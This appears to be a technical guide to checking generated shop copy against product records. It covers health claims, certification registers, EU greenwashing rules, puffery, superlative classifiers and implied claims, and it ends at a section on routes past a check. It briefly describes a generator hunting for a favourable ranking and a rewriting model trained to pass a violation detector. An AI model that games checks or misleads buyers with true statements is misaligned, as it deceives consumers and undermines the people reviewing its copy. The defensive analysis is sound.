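| "Magnesium contributes to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue in shift workers" | Population | Doubtful |
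| "Magnesium reduces tiredness within an hour" | Speed | Unsupported |
| "Tired? You're short of magnesium" | Cause | False for many readers |
| "Magnesium will end your tiredness" | Strength and certainty | False |

A statement that magnesium helps shift workers is hard for a verifier to judge. It seems to follow from the entry on the approved-claims list, because if magnesium helps people in general, it presumably helps shift workers too. But readers may think that somebody tested magnesium on shift workers.

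"You're short of magnesium" would be false for a reader who is tired only because they slept four hours. The statement also suggests that the reader's health will suffer without the product, which the European Parliament and Council forbid. The Department of Health also warns against mentioning symptoms of deficiency, even those that appear in an EFSA opinion.

A single added word can overstate a claim, as "Permanently" did in the sealant text from Xu and colleagues' test. In health claims, "always", "proven" and "fast" can have the same effect, so the matching system should check every added modifier.

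A shop can test its system on wordings that regulators have already accepted or refused, but a perfect score on a small set isn't very reassuring. If the system blocks all of 20 refused wordings, it could still let through as many as 14% of such wordings, at 95% confidence. If it blocks all of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

### Efficacy claims without a public list

No public list covers claims such as "cools a room in 90 seconds", so the seller has to link each one to its own tests.

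In November 2025, the ASA ruled against the sellers of four small portable coolers. It had found the ads with a monitoring system that uses AI to search for possible breaches. One ruling, *UAB Rara Digital* (2025), concerns the Airabreeze, whose seller claimed it "cools any room in 90 seconds for nearly zero cost". The ASA took this to mean that the device could quickly and cheaply cool any typical room in a house. The seller withdrew the ads but supplied no evidence, and the ASA thought it highly unlikely that such a small fan cooler could do this.

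A rough calculation supports that view. The same ad said the device worked perfectly in spaces of up to 398 square feet, or about 37 m². With a ceiling height of 2.4 m, such a room holds about 106 kg of air. Cooling that air by 5°C means removing about 535 kJ of heat, even without counting the walls and furniture:

535 kJ / 90 s ≈ 6 kW

That is roughly twice the cooling power of a typical air conditioner for one room.

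A program would pass an exact figure such as 398 square feet if someone had typed 398 into the product record. Exact figures look like measurements, but the same one can appear in ads for different brands. The Airabreeze ad called the device "98.7% cheaper" than air conditioners. *Electrical mini coolers*, advice from CAP, which writes the UK advertising code, quotes the same percentage from an ad for another brand, NuraBreeze.

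A third seller, Ecom7, told the ASA that it did not manage the advertising for its BrizaAC cooler. CAP advises that the seller was still responsible for the ads. A shop that leaves its copy to an agency or a generator should therefore expect to be held responsible for it. Ecom7's ad opened with the claim "Cool Any Room in Seconds", and ending with the question "Can this tiny cooler deliver?" did not make that claim acceptable.

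### Linking a claim to test conditions

An efficacy field needs more than a result. Suppose the magnesium tablets dissolve in water, and the seller wants to write "dissolves in 60 seconds". The test behind the claim might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Current formula |
| Result | Fully dissolved after 48 to 57 seconds |
| Number of tests | 20 |
| Conditions | 200 ml of water at 40°C, stirred |
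| Completed | 12 January 2026 |

The measured time matches the claim, but someone who drops a tablet into cold water will probably wait longer. The test supports only "dissolves within 60 seconds in warm water when stirred". If the shop wants to leave out the conditions, it has to test the product in the ways people normally use it. The claim "any room" would likewise require tests in large, hot and sunny rooms.

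The test's completion date matters because the UK code requires sellers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. A program can reject any claim whose test was completed after the claim was first advertised. It should also withdraw the claim when the product's formula changes, until someone decides whether the old test still applies.

An older ASA case, *John Mills Ltd*, shows how much can depend on what a test measures. It concerns the claim "up to 40%" for the Arctic Air, another small cooler. Clearcast, which checks British television advertisements, defended the claim with tests that included a hairdryer and a heat gun. Indoor tests, in rooms of up to 30.1°C, had given temperature differences of 5% to 36%, depending on where the device stood.

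Percentages are a poor way to describe temperature differences because they depend on the scale. A 36% drop from 30.1°C is about 10.8 degrees, but the same drop is only about 23% in Fahrenheit. The record should give the actual temperatures and where the thermometer was, because cool air in front of a fan doesn't mean the room is cool.

### The US standard

In the US, the FTC expects health claims to rest on "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning tests or studies that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. A program can check whether a study exists and whether it tested the same product, dose and effect, but an expert has to judge whether the study is good enough.

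A commentary on Mondaq describes a dispute over ASO's claim that its bandages healed wounds "2x faster". The National Advertising Division found the evidence inadequate. When ASO did not follow its recommendations, the case went to the FTC and the US Food and Drug Administration. For a claim like this, the record must also include what the product is being compared with, because a bandage might heal a wound twice as fast as no bandage but no faster than an ordinary one.

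### A company's own list of claims

A manufacturer can build its own approved-claims list from its tests. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Claim Advisor, a system developed with the consumer goods company P&G. Its claim log contains claims that the company's lawyers have approved, each with a number that leads to the supporting documents. Employees search the log by embedding similarity and get results within seconds.

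Liang and colleagues suggest that a company can directly reuse a logged claim for a similar variant of the product, but this is risky if nobody rechecks the conditions. For example, if a claim requires at least 56.25 mg of magnesium, it could be approved for tablets with 100 mg but would not be allowed for a children's version with 50 mg, even though the product descriptions are almost the same.

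Claim Advisor also writes new claims, using past consumer surveys as examples. In these surveys, people see a small set of claims and pick the best and the worst. One kind of example gives the model the claims that came second to sixth in a survey and asks for one that would beat them. Liang and colleagues tested 30 claims in each of three rounds:

| Round | Written by | Highly appealing |
|---|---|---|
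| 1 | People | 20% |
| 2 | Claim Advisor | 33% |
| 3 | Claim Advisor | 100% |

The rise to 100% is weaker evidence of better claims than it seems. A claim's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as the best. If each set contains five claims, the average score is 20% in every round, regardless of their quality. All 30 can count as highly appealing only if the cut-off is below 20% and people like them about equally. If the claims in each round competed only with one another, the result could mean that they had become more alike. Liang and colleagues did notice that too many instructions made the output repetitive.

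The system can also predict which claims people will prefer. A small model trained on about 100,000 examples from earlier surveys did this better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which identified any of the top three claims. But the surveys measured appeal, so a model trained on them would rank "ends tiredness" above the authorised wording if consumers preferred that phrase. New claims still need technical tests and legal review before the company can put them on a product.

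## Certification statements and the certificate register

A certification statement claims that a named body has found that a named thing meets a named standard. The words "Certified vegan" refer to someone else's decision, so the seller can't make them true through its own tests or legal review. The sample advertisement's statement is incomplete because it doesn't say who certified the tablets or under which standard.

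The product record has only "Vegan, valid to 31 March 2027". Suppose the certificate comes from The Vegan Society, a British charity that licenses a sunflower logo. A full entry would need these fields:

| Field | Content for the tablets | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The Vegan Society | Crediting the wrong body |
| Standard and version | The society's standards, with their date | Relying on rules that have since changed |
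| Holder | The manufacturer | A shop calling itself certified |
| Scope | This product, with its recipe version | Extending the claim to other products |
| Number | The issuer's reference | Matching a similar product |
| Validity | 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2027 | Using an expired certificate |
| Permitted wording and logo | What the licence allows | Claiming more than the issuer found |

Under The Vegan Society's *The Vegan Trademark Standards*, certification lasts 12 or 24 months, so the dates are plausible. Statements alongside the logo must match the product's certified status, so the last field works like a short list of approved claims.

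### Looking up a certificate

The Vegan Society's *Trademark search* covers more than 70,000 products and lets users search by product or by holder. A program could check the tablets like this:

1. Take the register's address from the shop's own list of issuers. A forged certificate could link to a forged register.
2. Search by certificate number or, if the register doesn't show numbers, by holder and product name together.
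3. Compare the product, dates and status with the record.
4. Store the result and the time of the lookup.

A search for "magnesium tablets" alone could find another company's tablets. A language model can suggest that "Magnesium 100 Tabs" and "Magnesium tablets 100 mg" are the same product, but a person should confirm the first match.

A certificate missing from the register may still be genuine, as the issuer may be slow to update its list. The shop should leave the claim out until the issuer confirms it. If the register is offline, the program can rely on the last result for a few days. With weekly lookups, a withdrawn certificate could stay in the copy for up to seven days after the register changes, and for three and a half on average. Daily lookups would reduce the maximum to one day with little extra work.

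When an issuer has no searchable register, the shop can ask it for written confirmation, store the dated reply and ask again at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months. A PDF certificate from the supplier isn't a substitute, because even a genuine one shows only what the issuer had decided when it signed. If the issuer doesn't reply, the copy shouldn't use "certified".

A trade mark register doesn't show whether a product is certified. IP Australia's *Trade mark 1944358*, the official entry for the logo "Vegan Australia Certified", gives the owner, the status "registered" and a renewal date in July 2028, but it doesn't list certified products. A program that treated "registered" as proof of certification would have checked the logo's registration, not whether the tablets were certified. The entry also covers only food, drink and restaurant classes, whereas dietary supplements normally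 belong to class 5.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate can apply to an ingredient, a product, a factory or a company, and a copy generator can easily confuse these when it shortens a text.

| Certificate for | Goes too far | Stays within the scope |
|---|---|---|
| The cocoa in a chocolate bar | "Certified fair-trade chocolate" | "Made with certified fair-trade cocoa" |
| The magnesium tablets | "A certified vegan brand" | "These tablets are certified vegan" |
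| A factory | "Certified tablets" | "Made in a factory certified to (standard)" |
| A company | "A certified product" | "From a company certified to (standard)" |

The Vegan Society licenses its logo for individual products rather than whole companies, as the law firm Boult explains in *The Vegan Society a licensing success story*. If the tablet brand also sells fish-oil capsules, "a certified vegan brand" is false. If it sells ten products and all ten have certificates, "all ten of our products are certified vegan" follows from the record, but only until the brand launches an eleventh.

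Exclusions belong in the scope field too. According to the European Commission's *Sustainable consumption actions*, Coca-Cola, Nestlé Waters and Danone agreed to change claims such as "This bottle is 100% recycled" after a complaint from a European consumer organisation. They must add "Excluding cap and label" directly beside the claim, in the same font size. A shop can store the exclusion with the claim so that the program inserts both. ICPEN (2025), an international network of consumer authorities, told fashion retailers to explain which components or processes a certificate covers if this isn't immediately clear.

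A certificate also covers only the property the issuer assessed. "Certified vegan" doesn't mean "milk-free", because traces of milk can get into a vegan product during manufacturing. safefood's *Vegan food labelling* reports British research in which 54% of people hypersensitive to animal products had used vegan labels as a guide. The generator must never derive a free-from claim from a vegan certificate, because a free-from claim requires a risk assessment of the whole supply chain, including tests of the finished product.

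### Expiry, renewal and new recipes

Suppose the generator writes a product description in January 2027 and the shop caches it. On 1 April the page still calls the tablets "certified vegan", although the certificate expired the night before. The shop can prevent this by giving every text an expiry date, equal to the earliest end date among the facts it uses. For a description that mentions only the composition and the certificate, that is 31 March. The shop has to withdraw search advertisements and marketplace listings in advance, as it does before a price rise.

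If the issuer renews the certificate on 10 April, the shop can't call the tablets "certified" for nine days. It can still call them vegan if it has evidence of their composition, because that statement doesn't depend on the certificate.

A certificate can also stop applying before its end date. The Vegan Society requires holders to report any change of ingredient, supplier or manufacturing process and to obtain approval again before they continue using the logo. Many tablets contain magnesium stearate, a lubricant made from either animal or plant fat, so a new supplier could make the tablets non-vegan without changing the ingredients list. The manufacturer's system should suspend the claim whenever the recipe version or a supplier changes. A shop that only resells the tablets won't see the change, so its contract should require the manufacturer to report it.

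### Claims that resemble certification

"Lab tested" names no laboratory, standard or result, and it would be true of tablets that failed the test. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which amends EU consumer law, lists test results among the product characteristics about which sellers mustn't mislead buyers. If the shop has a report, the copy can state what the laboratory measured, for example "100 mg of magnesium per daily dose, measured by an independent laboratory in March 2026". The program should block the phrase "lab tested" if the shop has no report.

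"FDA registered" can be true and still mislead. US law requires factories that make food for the American market, including supplements, to register with the Food and Drug Administration. Registration lists the factory but doesn't mean the agency has approved the tablets. EU law has long banned claims that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't. The shop may need the registration number for its own paperwork, but it should mark the field as unavailable to the copy generator.

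"Meets The Vegan Society's standards" doesn't literally claim certification, and a seller may have correctly judged that its recipe follows the rules. The program can accept a certificate as evidence for "meets the standard", but it must not accept the seller's own assessment as evidence for "certified" or the logo. Sellers can make mistakes in good faith. The Vegetarian Society, another British certifier, finds companies marketing products with honey as vegan because they reason that no animal has died. "Contains no animal ingredients" is better copy for an uncertified product because the seller can check it.

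A genuine logo can also appear on a product that nobody certified. The Vegan Society's *A statement regarding a misuse of The Vegan Trademark* concerns Chocoreale, a De Rit product that carried the logo although it contained honey and wasn't in the register. An image check would have passed the logo as genuine, but a register lookup would have caught the misuse. The Vegan Society's *Trademark Misuse Policy 2026* (2026) gives an address where anyone can report such cases.

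A seal the seller invented has no outside issuer. A generator asked to make the page look more trustworthy could write "Premium Purity Seal" or draw a round badge with a tick. The shop can block any seal, in text or image, whose issuer isn't on its list. The fashion platform Zalando first marked products with its own sustainability flag and later with icons such as a leaf or a tree. After talks with the European Commission and national authorities, it agreed to remove them and state specific attributes instead, such as the percentage of recycled material.

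### Directive 2024/825

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union has required its member states to ban sustainability labels that have neither a public authority nor a certification scheme behind them. A sustainability label is any voluntary trust or quality mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. A certification scheme has to meet these conditions:

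- The scheme publishes its requirements and is open to every trader willing and able to meet them, on fair terms.
- Its owner develops the requirements with experts and other interested parties.
- The owner can suspend or withdraw the label if a trader breaks the rules.
- A competent third party, independent of both owner and trader, monitors compliance.

The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that a seller may own the scheme behind its label if a separate legal entity does the monitoring. A shop could therefore turn an invented "Planet Choice" badge into a lawful label, though it would have to let competitors use it. In the Commission's view, even a label from a public authority outside the EU needs a certification scheme.

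The directive also bans generic environmental claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". Sellers can do this with the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel such as the Blue Angel, or top performance under another EU law, such as energy class A. The performance has to match the claim, so the EU Ecolabel supports "green" but supports "biodegradable" only if the criteria for that product type cover biodegradability. Sellers can't justify "sustainable" with environmental performance alone, because the word also refers to social conditions.

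A claim isn't generic if its precise meaning appears clearly and prominently on the same medium. But a seller may not present a benefit of one part as a benefit of the whole product, or call a product climate neutral because of offsetting, which means paying for emission cuts elsewhere. If the tablets come in a recycled box and have a vegan certificate but no ecolabel, the rules would give these results:

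| Copy for the tablets | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Eco-friendly magnesium" | Block | Generic, with no ecolabel |
| "Made with recycled material" | Block | Only the box is recycled |
| "Box made of 100% recycled cardboard" | Pass, with evidence | Specific and limited to the box |
| "Climate-neutral tablets", through offsetting | Block | Banned for products |
| "Certified vegan" | Pass, with a valid certificate | No environmental benefit mentioned |
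| "Vegan, so better for the planet" | Block | Adds a generic environmental claim |

The vegan certificate is the least certain case. The Commission says whether a vegan label counts as a sustainability label depends on its context and on how the average consumer understands it, partly because animal welfare is a social characteristic. Legal 500's *EmpCo D-Day has come and gone* (2026) calls vegan logos a grey area. In its view, a plant image and the colour green don't automatically break the rules, but an uncertified logo mustn't look like an official certification mark. The Commission's answers aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

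### Where the rules stand

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. By the end of May 2026, the Commission had started proceedings against 20 member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches legal action as countries miss key green, health policy deadlines*. Mayer Brown's *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026), published on 17 November, counts eight states that had notified no measure, with France still unfinished. Three weeks earlier, Slaughter and May's *Blacklisted In Brussels* (2026) had counted 21 states with notified measures, which would leave six without. A shop should check each country it sells to rather than rely on either total. Even where national laws are late, the older EU rules on misleading practices could already cover greenwashing, according to Mondaq's *The EU EmpCo Directive*.

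There is no transition period. In June 2026, national authorities agreed that they could be lenient about packaging already in circulation, but they expect sellers to update online claims. Austria went further and allowed three more years for goods already produced. Greenpeace's *EmpCo* (2026) announced a complaint to the Commission, arguing that Austria's extension breaks EU law.

For the banned practices, regulators no longer have to prove that a claim was likely to influence buyers, and each state must set a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover, according to Slaughter and May. The directive doesn't apply in the UK. Calling a product "eco-friendly" isn't automatically unlawful there, but misusing a trust or quality mark is. A separate EU proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have added more detailed rules on verification, but it stalled in summer 2025, according to Legal 500's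 *Talk Green, Prove Green* (2026).

### What a checking system has to add

A program that passes praise without consulting the record, like the one that checks finished copy, will now pass unlawful text. In the EU, the program has to treat "gentle on the environment" as an environmental claim rather than praise, and look for an ecolabel or a specification. Mayer Brown notes that a retailer is responsible if it calls something "eco-friendly" on its own product page, so the shop can't blame the manufacturer for the phrase.

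Sustainability labels need two lookups, one to check whether the certificate covers the product and one to check whether the scheme meets the EU's conditions. According to Mondaq, well-known labels don't automatically comply, so the shop should store the scheme's published terms, the name of the independent monitor and the date the shop checked the scheme.

The program also has to check statements together. "Certified vegan" and "better for the planet" could come from different templates and be checked separately, but side by side they can make a dietary label look like an environmental one. Images also need to be checked with the text around them. A green leaf alone isn't a generic claim, because the definition covers only written and spoken claims, but a leaf beside the word "natural" may be.

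Short formats leave little room for a specification. "Climate-friendly packaging" has 26 characters and fits into a search headline. The European Union's example of a specific alternative, "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources", has 74. The Commission advises that a seller without room to specify a claim should generally not make it. The program should keep a claim and its specification together, as with a discount and its reference price.

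A simple list of banned words would block some lawful copy. EU rules on organic food allow "bio" and "eco" for products that comply with them, and those rules take precedence. The program therefore needs to check the product's category and organic status before it rejects either word.

Finally, each stored text needs a record of which version of the rules the program applied to it. An "eco-friendly" description that passed every earlier check could become unlawful on 27 September 2026, and no change in the product record would trigger a new check.

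## Superlatives, and which of them can be verified

A shop that wants to use a superlative for its magnesium tablets has to work out what would make it true, because no register lists the best ones. The tablets' sales rank already shows that "the best-seller in its category" is false, but nothing in the product record could confirm or refute "the loveliest tablets".

*Superlatives in Context* (Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues, 2024) breaks a superlative into the thing it singles out, the set it compares that thing with, and the property it compares them on. A shop can measure some properties on its own and others only with data on every rival, while some are matters of taste.

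| Type | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | "Best-selling magnesium in this shop in November" | November sales of every magnesium product in the shop |
| Measurable but unbounded | "The strongest magnesium" | An agreed measure of strength, and data on every rival product |
| Evaluative | "The loveliest tablets" | Nothing that anyone could measure |

If "the strongest" means the most magnesium per daily dose, a single rival with 150 mg refutes the claim, but proving it would take data on every magnesium product on sale. The shop could instead say "the most magnesium per daily dose of any tablets in our shop", which it can check against its own catalogue. "Strongest" can also suggest a stronger effect on the body, which would make it a health claim.

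Some words fit more than one type. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) discusses a US case about the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta". The court considered "favorite" too vague to test, because it could mean the pasta people buy most or the one they like best but can't often afford. A shop with sales data can avoid this ambiguity by writing "most bought".

### Choosing a ranking

"Best-selling" is a measurable claim, but the rank field for the tablets omits the period and whether the shop counted packs or revenue. The tablets sell two packs a day at €18 each, which brings in €36. If the top seller by packs sells three a day at €10 each, it brings in €30, so the tablets are second by packs and first by revenue. Most readers will probably take "best-selling" to mean packs.

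A generator with access to the sales data could also search for a category in which the tablets come first, such as "vegan magnesium tablets under €20". If the tablets match ten of the shop's search filters, and each filter can be on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible categories. With four periods and two measures, there are 8,192 rankings, and the tablets need to lead only one. Many of these rankings will contain the same few products, but the tablets are still likely to come first in at least one.

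The shop should therefore choose its categories, periods and measure before it looks at the results, and require a minimum number of products in each category. Completed months are the best periods because later sales can't change their rankings, although returns might.

### Puffery and its legal tests

Puffery is praise that a seller can expect readers not to take as a statement of fact. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, recognises at least two forms. One is a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Another is a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion.

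The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive allows the common practice of making exaggerated or non-literal statements. The UK advertising code allows obvious exaggerations that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, as long as they don't materially mislead.

These tests depend on context as well as wording. ANA's *Use of Puffery in Advertising* describes Pizza Hut's suit against Papa John's over the slogan "Better ingredients. Better pizza." The appeals court held that the slogan alone was a general statement of superiority, but that it took on a factual meaning beside advertisements that made specific claims about sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't proved that the slogan influenced buyers.

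Whether a statement counts as puffery can also depend on who says it. In a US advertisement for TheraBreath mouthwash, the brand's founder, a dentist in a white coat, said, "It's a better mouthwash. I guarantee it." Mon (2025), in *NAD Holds Puffery Analysis Depends on Material Connection Disclosure*, reports that whether this was puffery depended partly on whether the advertisement disclosed his connection to the brand. A generator can therefore turn an opinion into a claim by attributing the same sentence to an expert.

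### "World's Highest Quality"

The US National Advertising Division (NAD), which made the mouthwash decision, also ruled in August 2026 on "World's Highest Quality", a slogan Howies Hockey used for its athletic and hockey tape. A competitor, Mueller Sports Medicine, had challenged the slogan.

Howies Hockey's slogan "World's Highest Quality" appeared alone on packaging and shop displays, where the National Advertising Division (NAD) considered it puffery, an expression of corporate pride. On web pages, social media and retailers' sites, it appeared beside descriptions of the tape's features, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Heated Rivalry* lists as tensile strength, durability and tear ability. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Howies Hockey “World’s Highest Quality” Claims Supported* (2026), those descriptions made the slogan an objective claim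 about performance, which Howies needed to substantiate. Howies had no evidence that its tape was superior, and it agreed to follow NAD's recommendation to change or drop the claim where it appeared beside those descriptions.

A month earlier, NAD had applied similar reasoning to "World's Best Smelling Sunscreen". Loeb & Loeb's *Puffery or Not* (2026) reports that NAD considered the slogan puffery on its own but an unsupported claim when the advertiser tied it to customer reviews.

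Under the Howies decision, the more measurable facts a shop includes to ground its copy, the harder it is to excuse the praise around them. "The world's finest magnesium" might be puffery on a banner, but adding the verified figure "100 mg per daily dose" could turn it into a claim that the shop can't prove. The slogan may not be safe anywhere on a product page, since these pages nearly always give the composition. Search platforms that combine headlines can also put the slogan next to the figure.

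### Do readers discount puffery?

The usual defence of puffery is that readers recognise a sales pitch. Judge Learned Hand wrote that anyone who takes such talk seriously "suffers from his own credulity". *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) describes the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory that consumers become sceptical of advertising as they learn how it tries to influence them. US consumer protection enforcement has relied on this theory since the 1990s to separate puffery from misleading messages.

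Tushnet objects that courts assume this without evidence. Her example is the sugar company C&H, which a 1977 order barred from calling its brand superior without substantiation. In 1995, the FTC relaxed the order because competitors were gaining from puffery that C&H couldn't answer. Tushnet argues that if C&H needed puffery to compete, puffery was affecting what people bought. This is good evidence that puffery sells, but it doesn't show that puffery deceives, since a jingle can also sell sugar without giving anyone a false belief.

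In FTC research on the claims "green" and "eco-friendly", 61% of consumers thought the product was made from recycled materials, 53% that it was biodegradable and 27% that it had no negative environmental impact. Tushnet says that almost any US court would act if a claim deceived 25% of consumers, after subtracting those whom a control advertisement would also mislead. The FTC figures may not include that subtraction, and "green" isn't a superlative, but the research does show that consumers can draw factual conclusions from vague claims.

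Hoffman's *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (2006) likewise argues that courts underestimate how often people rely on exaggerated praise and how many facts it conveys. It describes a student who said he chose a law school largely because its dean promised "friendly interaction" between students and professors. A professor later shouted at him for being unprepared. The jury found the school liable for fraud, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the promise was akin to puffing. The jury's verdict gives Hoffman's argument some support because jurors are closer to ordinary readers than judges are, but a single verdict is weak evidence.

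The Howies decision doesn't settle the question either, because neither company submitted evidence of how consumers understood the slogan. A shop could test its own copy by showing one group of readers "100 mg per daily dose" and another group the same figure under "The world's finest magnesium". It would then ask both groups whether the tablets contain more magnesium than most others. If 10% of the first group and 35% of the second said yes, the slogan would have misled about a quarter of readers.

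Tushnet would still exempt praise that courts cannot evaluate, such as "the loveliest". She objects to exempting a claim that conveys a testable fact merely because judges assume nobody believes it.

### China's ban

In China, even a superlative that the seller can prove may be unlawful. AppInChina's *Advertising Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2021)* (2021) translates Article 9, which prohibits "national level", "highest level", "best" and similar terms. An English text from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has "the most" where AppInChina has "highest level", so a shop should build its list of banned words from the Chinese original.

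The phrase "similar wordings" caused trouble. China Briefing's *Chinese Advertising Law* reports that authorities seemed to apply the ban to almost any superlative in any context, which led to excessive punishment. GALA's *SAMR Published Final Guidance for the Use of Superlative Adjectives in Advertising* reports that this broad enforcement produced a long unofficial list of forbidden words.

In 2023, China's market regulator, SAMR, issued a guideline to narrow the ban on absolute terms in advertising. Covington's *SAMR Issues Guideline on Absolute Terms in Advertisements* (2023) explains that SAMR interprets the law by its purpose, which is to protect consumers' right to accurate information and prevent harm. ChemLinked's *China Consults on an Enforcement Guidance on the Use of Absolute Terms* describes the earlier draft, which required advertisers to be able to prove the absolute terms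 they used. A minor first offence could go unpunished if the advertiser corrected it promptly.

A later SAMR consultation draft, translated by GMT8 Press, would deny one of the guideline's exemptions to "number one" claims about an industry narrower than the national classification or an area smaller than a province. A claim to rank first within a single shop would probably not qualify for the exemption. A checking system therefore needs to check the market a claim covers as well as the rank.

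### A word list and a classifier

The simplest filter blocks any copy that contains a listed word. *E-VAds* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models understand short shopping videos, uses such a rule. Its instructions count "#1", "best" and "only" as violations, but exempt sensory words such as "soft" and "warm".

A word list is fast and easy to explain, but it flags a word regardless of how it is used in the sentence. Searching for grammatical superlatives has a similar problem. Pyatkin and colleagues used a program to tag superlative adjectives and adverbs, and found that 1,319 of the 4,465 tagged cases weren't superlatives in meaning, including phrases such as "at least".

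A classifier asks whether the sentence ranks the product against others and, if so, whether it names the measure, comparison group, place and period:

```
check_superlative(s, record):
    if s does not rank the product: return pass
    for part in measure, group, place, period:
        if s does not name part: return block
    rank = look_up(record, measure, group, place, period)
    if rank is missing: return block
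    if rank equals the rank claimed in s: return pass
    return block
```

Suppose the shop's completed record shows that the tablets rank second among its magnesium products by packs sold in November. The word list contains "best", "No. 1", "only", "top" and "strongest". "Pass" means only that the sentence goes on to the other checks, such as those for stock and dates.

| Sentence | Word list | Classifier |
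|---|---|---|
| "Best before March 2028" | Block | Pass: no ranking |
| "Only 14 left" | Block | Pass: no ranking |
| "Our second best-selling magnesium in November" | Block | Pass: matches the record |
| "The best-selling magnesium in this shop in November" | Block | Block: the rank is second |
| "The strongest magnesium" | Block | Block: no measure, place or period |
| "Outsells every other magnesium in our shop" | Pass | Block: no period |
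| "Nothing comes close" | Pass | Block: all four parts missing |
| "The loveliest tablets you'll ever swallow" | Pass | Block: no measure |

The word list blocks three harmless sentences and passes a false one, "Outsells every other magnesium in our shop". It also passes "Nothing comes close", which could become an objective claim if placed next to the magnesium content. The classifier's only doubtful decision is to block "the loveliest", but these results assume that it classifies every sentence correctly.

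The shop could allow evaluative praise if deleting it leaves the factual content unchanged. Deleting "lovely" from "lovely vegan tablets" removes no factual claim, but deleting "best-selling" would. *Hype or not* (2025) uses a similar deletion question to help people label promotional adjectives in biomedical texts. After the Howies decision, a shop selling in the US should also check that the praise isn't next to a measurable feature.

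Requiring all four parts will block a lot of ordinary language. About 42% of the superlatives that Pyatkin and colleagues studied left something implicit, including about half of those in Amazon product reviews. A model could infer the missing parts from the surrounding text, but GPT-4, given the whole paragraph, identified the comparison group correctly in only 63% of implicit cases. Current models are probably better, but requiring the generator to state the missing part is still safer than having the classifier infer it, because a wrong inference could make a false claim look true.

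Absolute words need checking too, even when they don't compare the product with others. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a generated suitcase advertisement that promised "unbreakable" resilience, although the product record said only "scratch-resistant" and "tough". A list of superlatives would have missed the word, but a language model that compared the script with the record flagged it. All three human reviewers agreed with the flag, though they had seen the model's finding first.

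### Accuracy on advertising platforms

Tencent, a Chinese technology company with a large advertising business, has published results for filters that look for exaggeration in video advertisements. Precision is the share of flagged advertisements that really do exaggerate, and recall is the share of exaggerated advertisements that the filter flags. The figures below come from *RAVEN*, by Ji, Yang and colleagues (2025), and their follow-up, *RAVEN++* (2025).

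| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Older small models | 68.1% | 53.2% |
| RAVEN | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| RAVEN++ | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| RAVEN++, naming the type of exaggeration | 73.5% | 65.4% |

For every 100 exaggerated advertisements in the test data, RAVEN++ found 84 and also flagged about nine that were not exaggerated. It was much less reliable at naming the type of exaggeration, which a generator would need to correct the copy.

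Tencent lets advertisers appeal a rejection, and people also review random samples of published ads. A shop needs both kinds of review, because advertisers have no reason to appeal when a filter wrongly passes their copy.

Correcting a superlative seems easier than correcting other exaggerations. In *R^3*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained another Tencent system to rewrite rejected advertisements. After rewriting, 98.9% of the ads with superlatives complied with the platform's policy, compared with 76.2% of the ads with misleading exaggerations, such as the claim that a cream makes people "look 20 years younger instantly". Deleting "No. 1" often removes the whole problem, while an exaggerated effect can run through the entire sentence. The researchers warn in their instructions that changing "No.1" to "First Choice" can still break the rules.

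The training rewarded texts that passed Tencent's own violation detector, so high compliance partly reflects how well the system learned to pass it. The policy also treats "No.1" as a violation because of its wording, without checking a sales rank. A shop therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how often a classifier would correctly verify "our second best-selling magnesium in November". To measure that, the shop would have to plant wrong ranks, months and categories in its own copy and count how many the classifier catches.

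## Implied claims that a literal check does not see

A generator could write about the magnesium tablets, "At this rate, our 14 packs will be gone in a week." Both numbers match the product record, but many readers would conclude that they can't buy the tablets after that, even though a delivery is due in four days. Readers draw this conclusion themselves, so a check that tests only the words will pass the sentence.

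### Entailment, presupposition and implicature

The verifiers described so far test entailment: nobody can accept "14 packs left" and deny "fewer than 20 packs left".

A presupposition is something a reader has to accept for a sentence to make sense. "Our best-selling magnesium is back" presupposes that the tablets are the shop's best-selling magnesium. So do the denial "Our best-selling magnesium isn't back" and the question "Is our best-selling magnesium back?", and linguists use this persistence as a test for presuppositions. A program that reduces the first sentence to "the tablets are in stock" drops the best-seller claim, so it can't catch that claim if it is false.

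Presuppositions can affect what people remember. Harris, in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film of a car accident. The film showed no broken headlight, but more people reported one when she asked whether they had seen "the broken headlight" than when she asked about "a broken headlight".

An implicature is something a reader infers from the writer's choice to say one thing rather than another. For example, "Our 14 packs will be gone in a week" suggests that it will be hard to get more. The writer can cancel that implicature without contradiction by adding "but 200 more arrive in four days." Trying to cancel an entailment produces a contradiction, as in "14 packs left, but not fewer than 20." John D. May lists about a dozen terms for suggestions that a text conveys without entailing them, and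 Harris prefers "pragmatic inference".

Paltering is misleading people with true statements. The word usually implies intent, but a shop can ignore intent when it checks copy, because the reader forms the same false belief either way.

### Six routes past the check

The inferences in this table are plausible guesses, which a shop would have to test on readers.

| Route | Copy | Likely inference | Field that contradicts it |
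|---|---|---|---|
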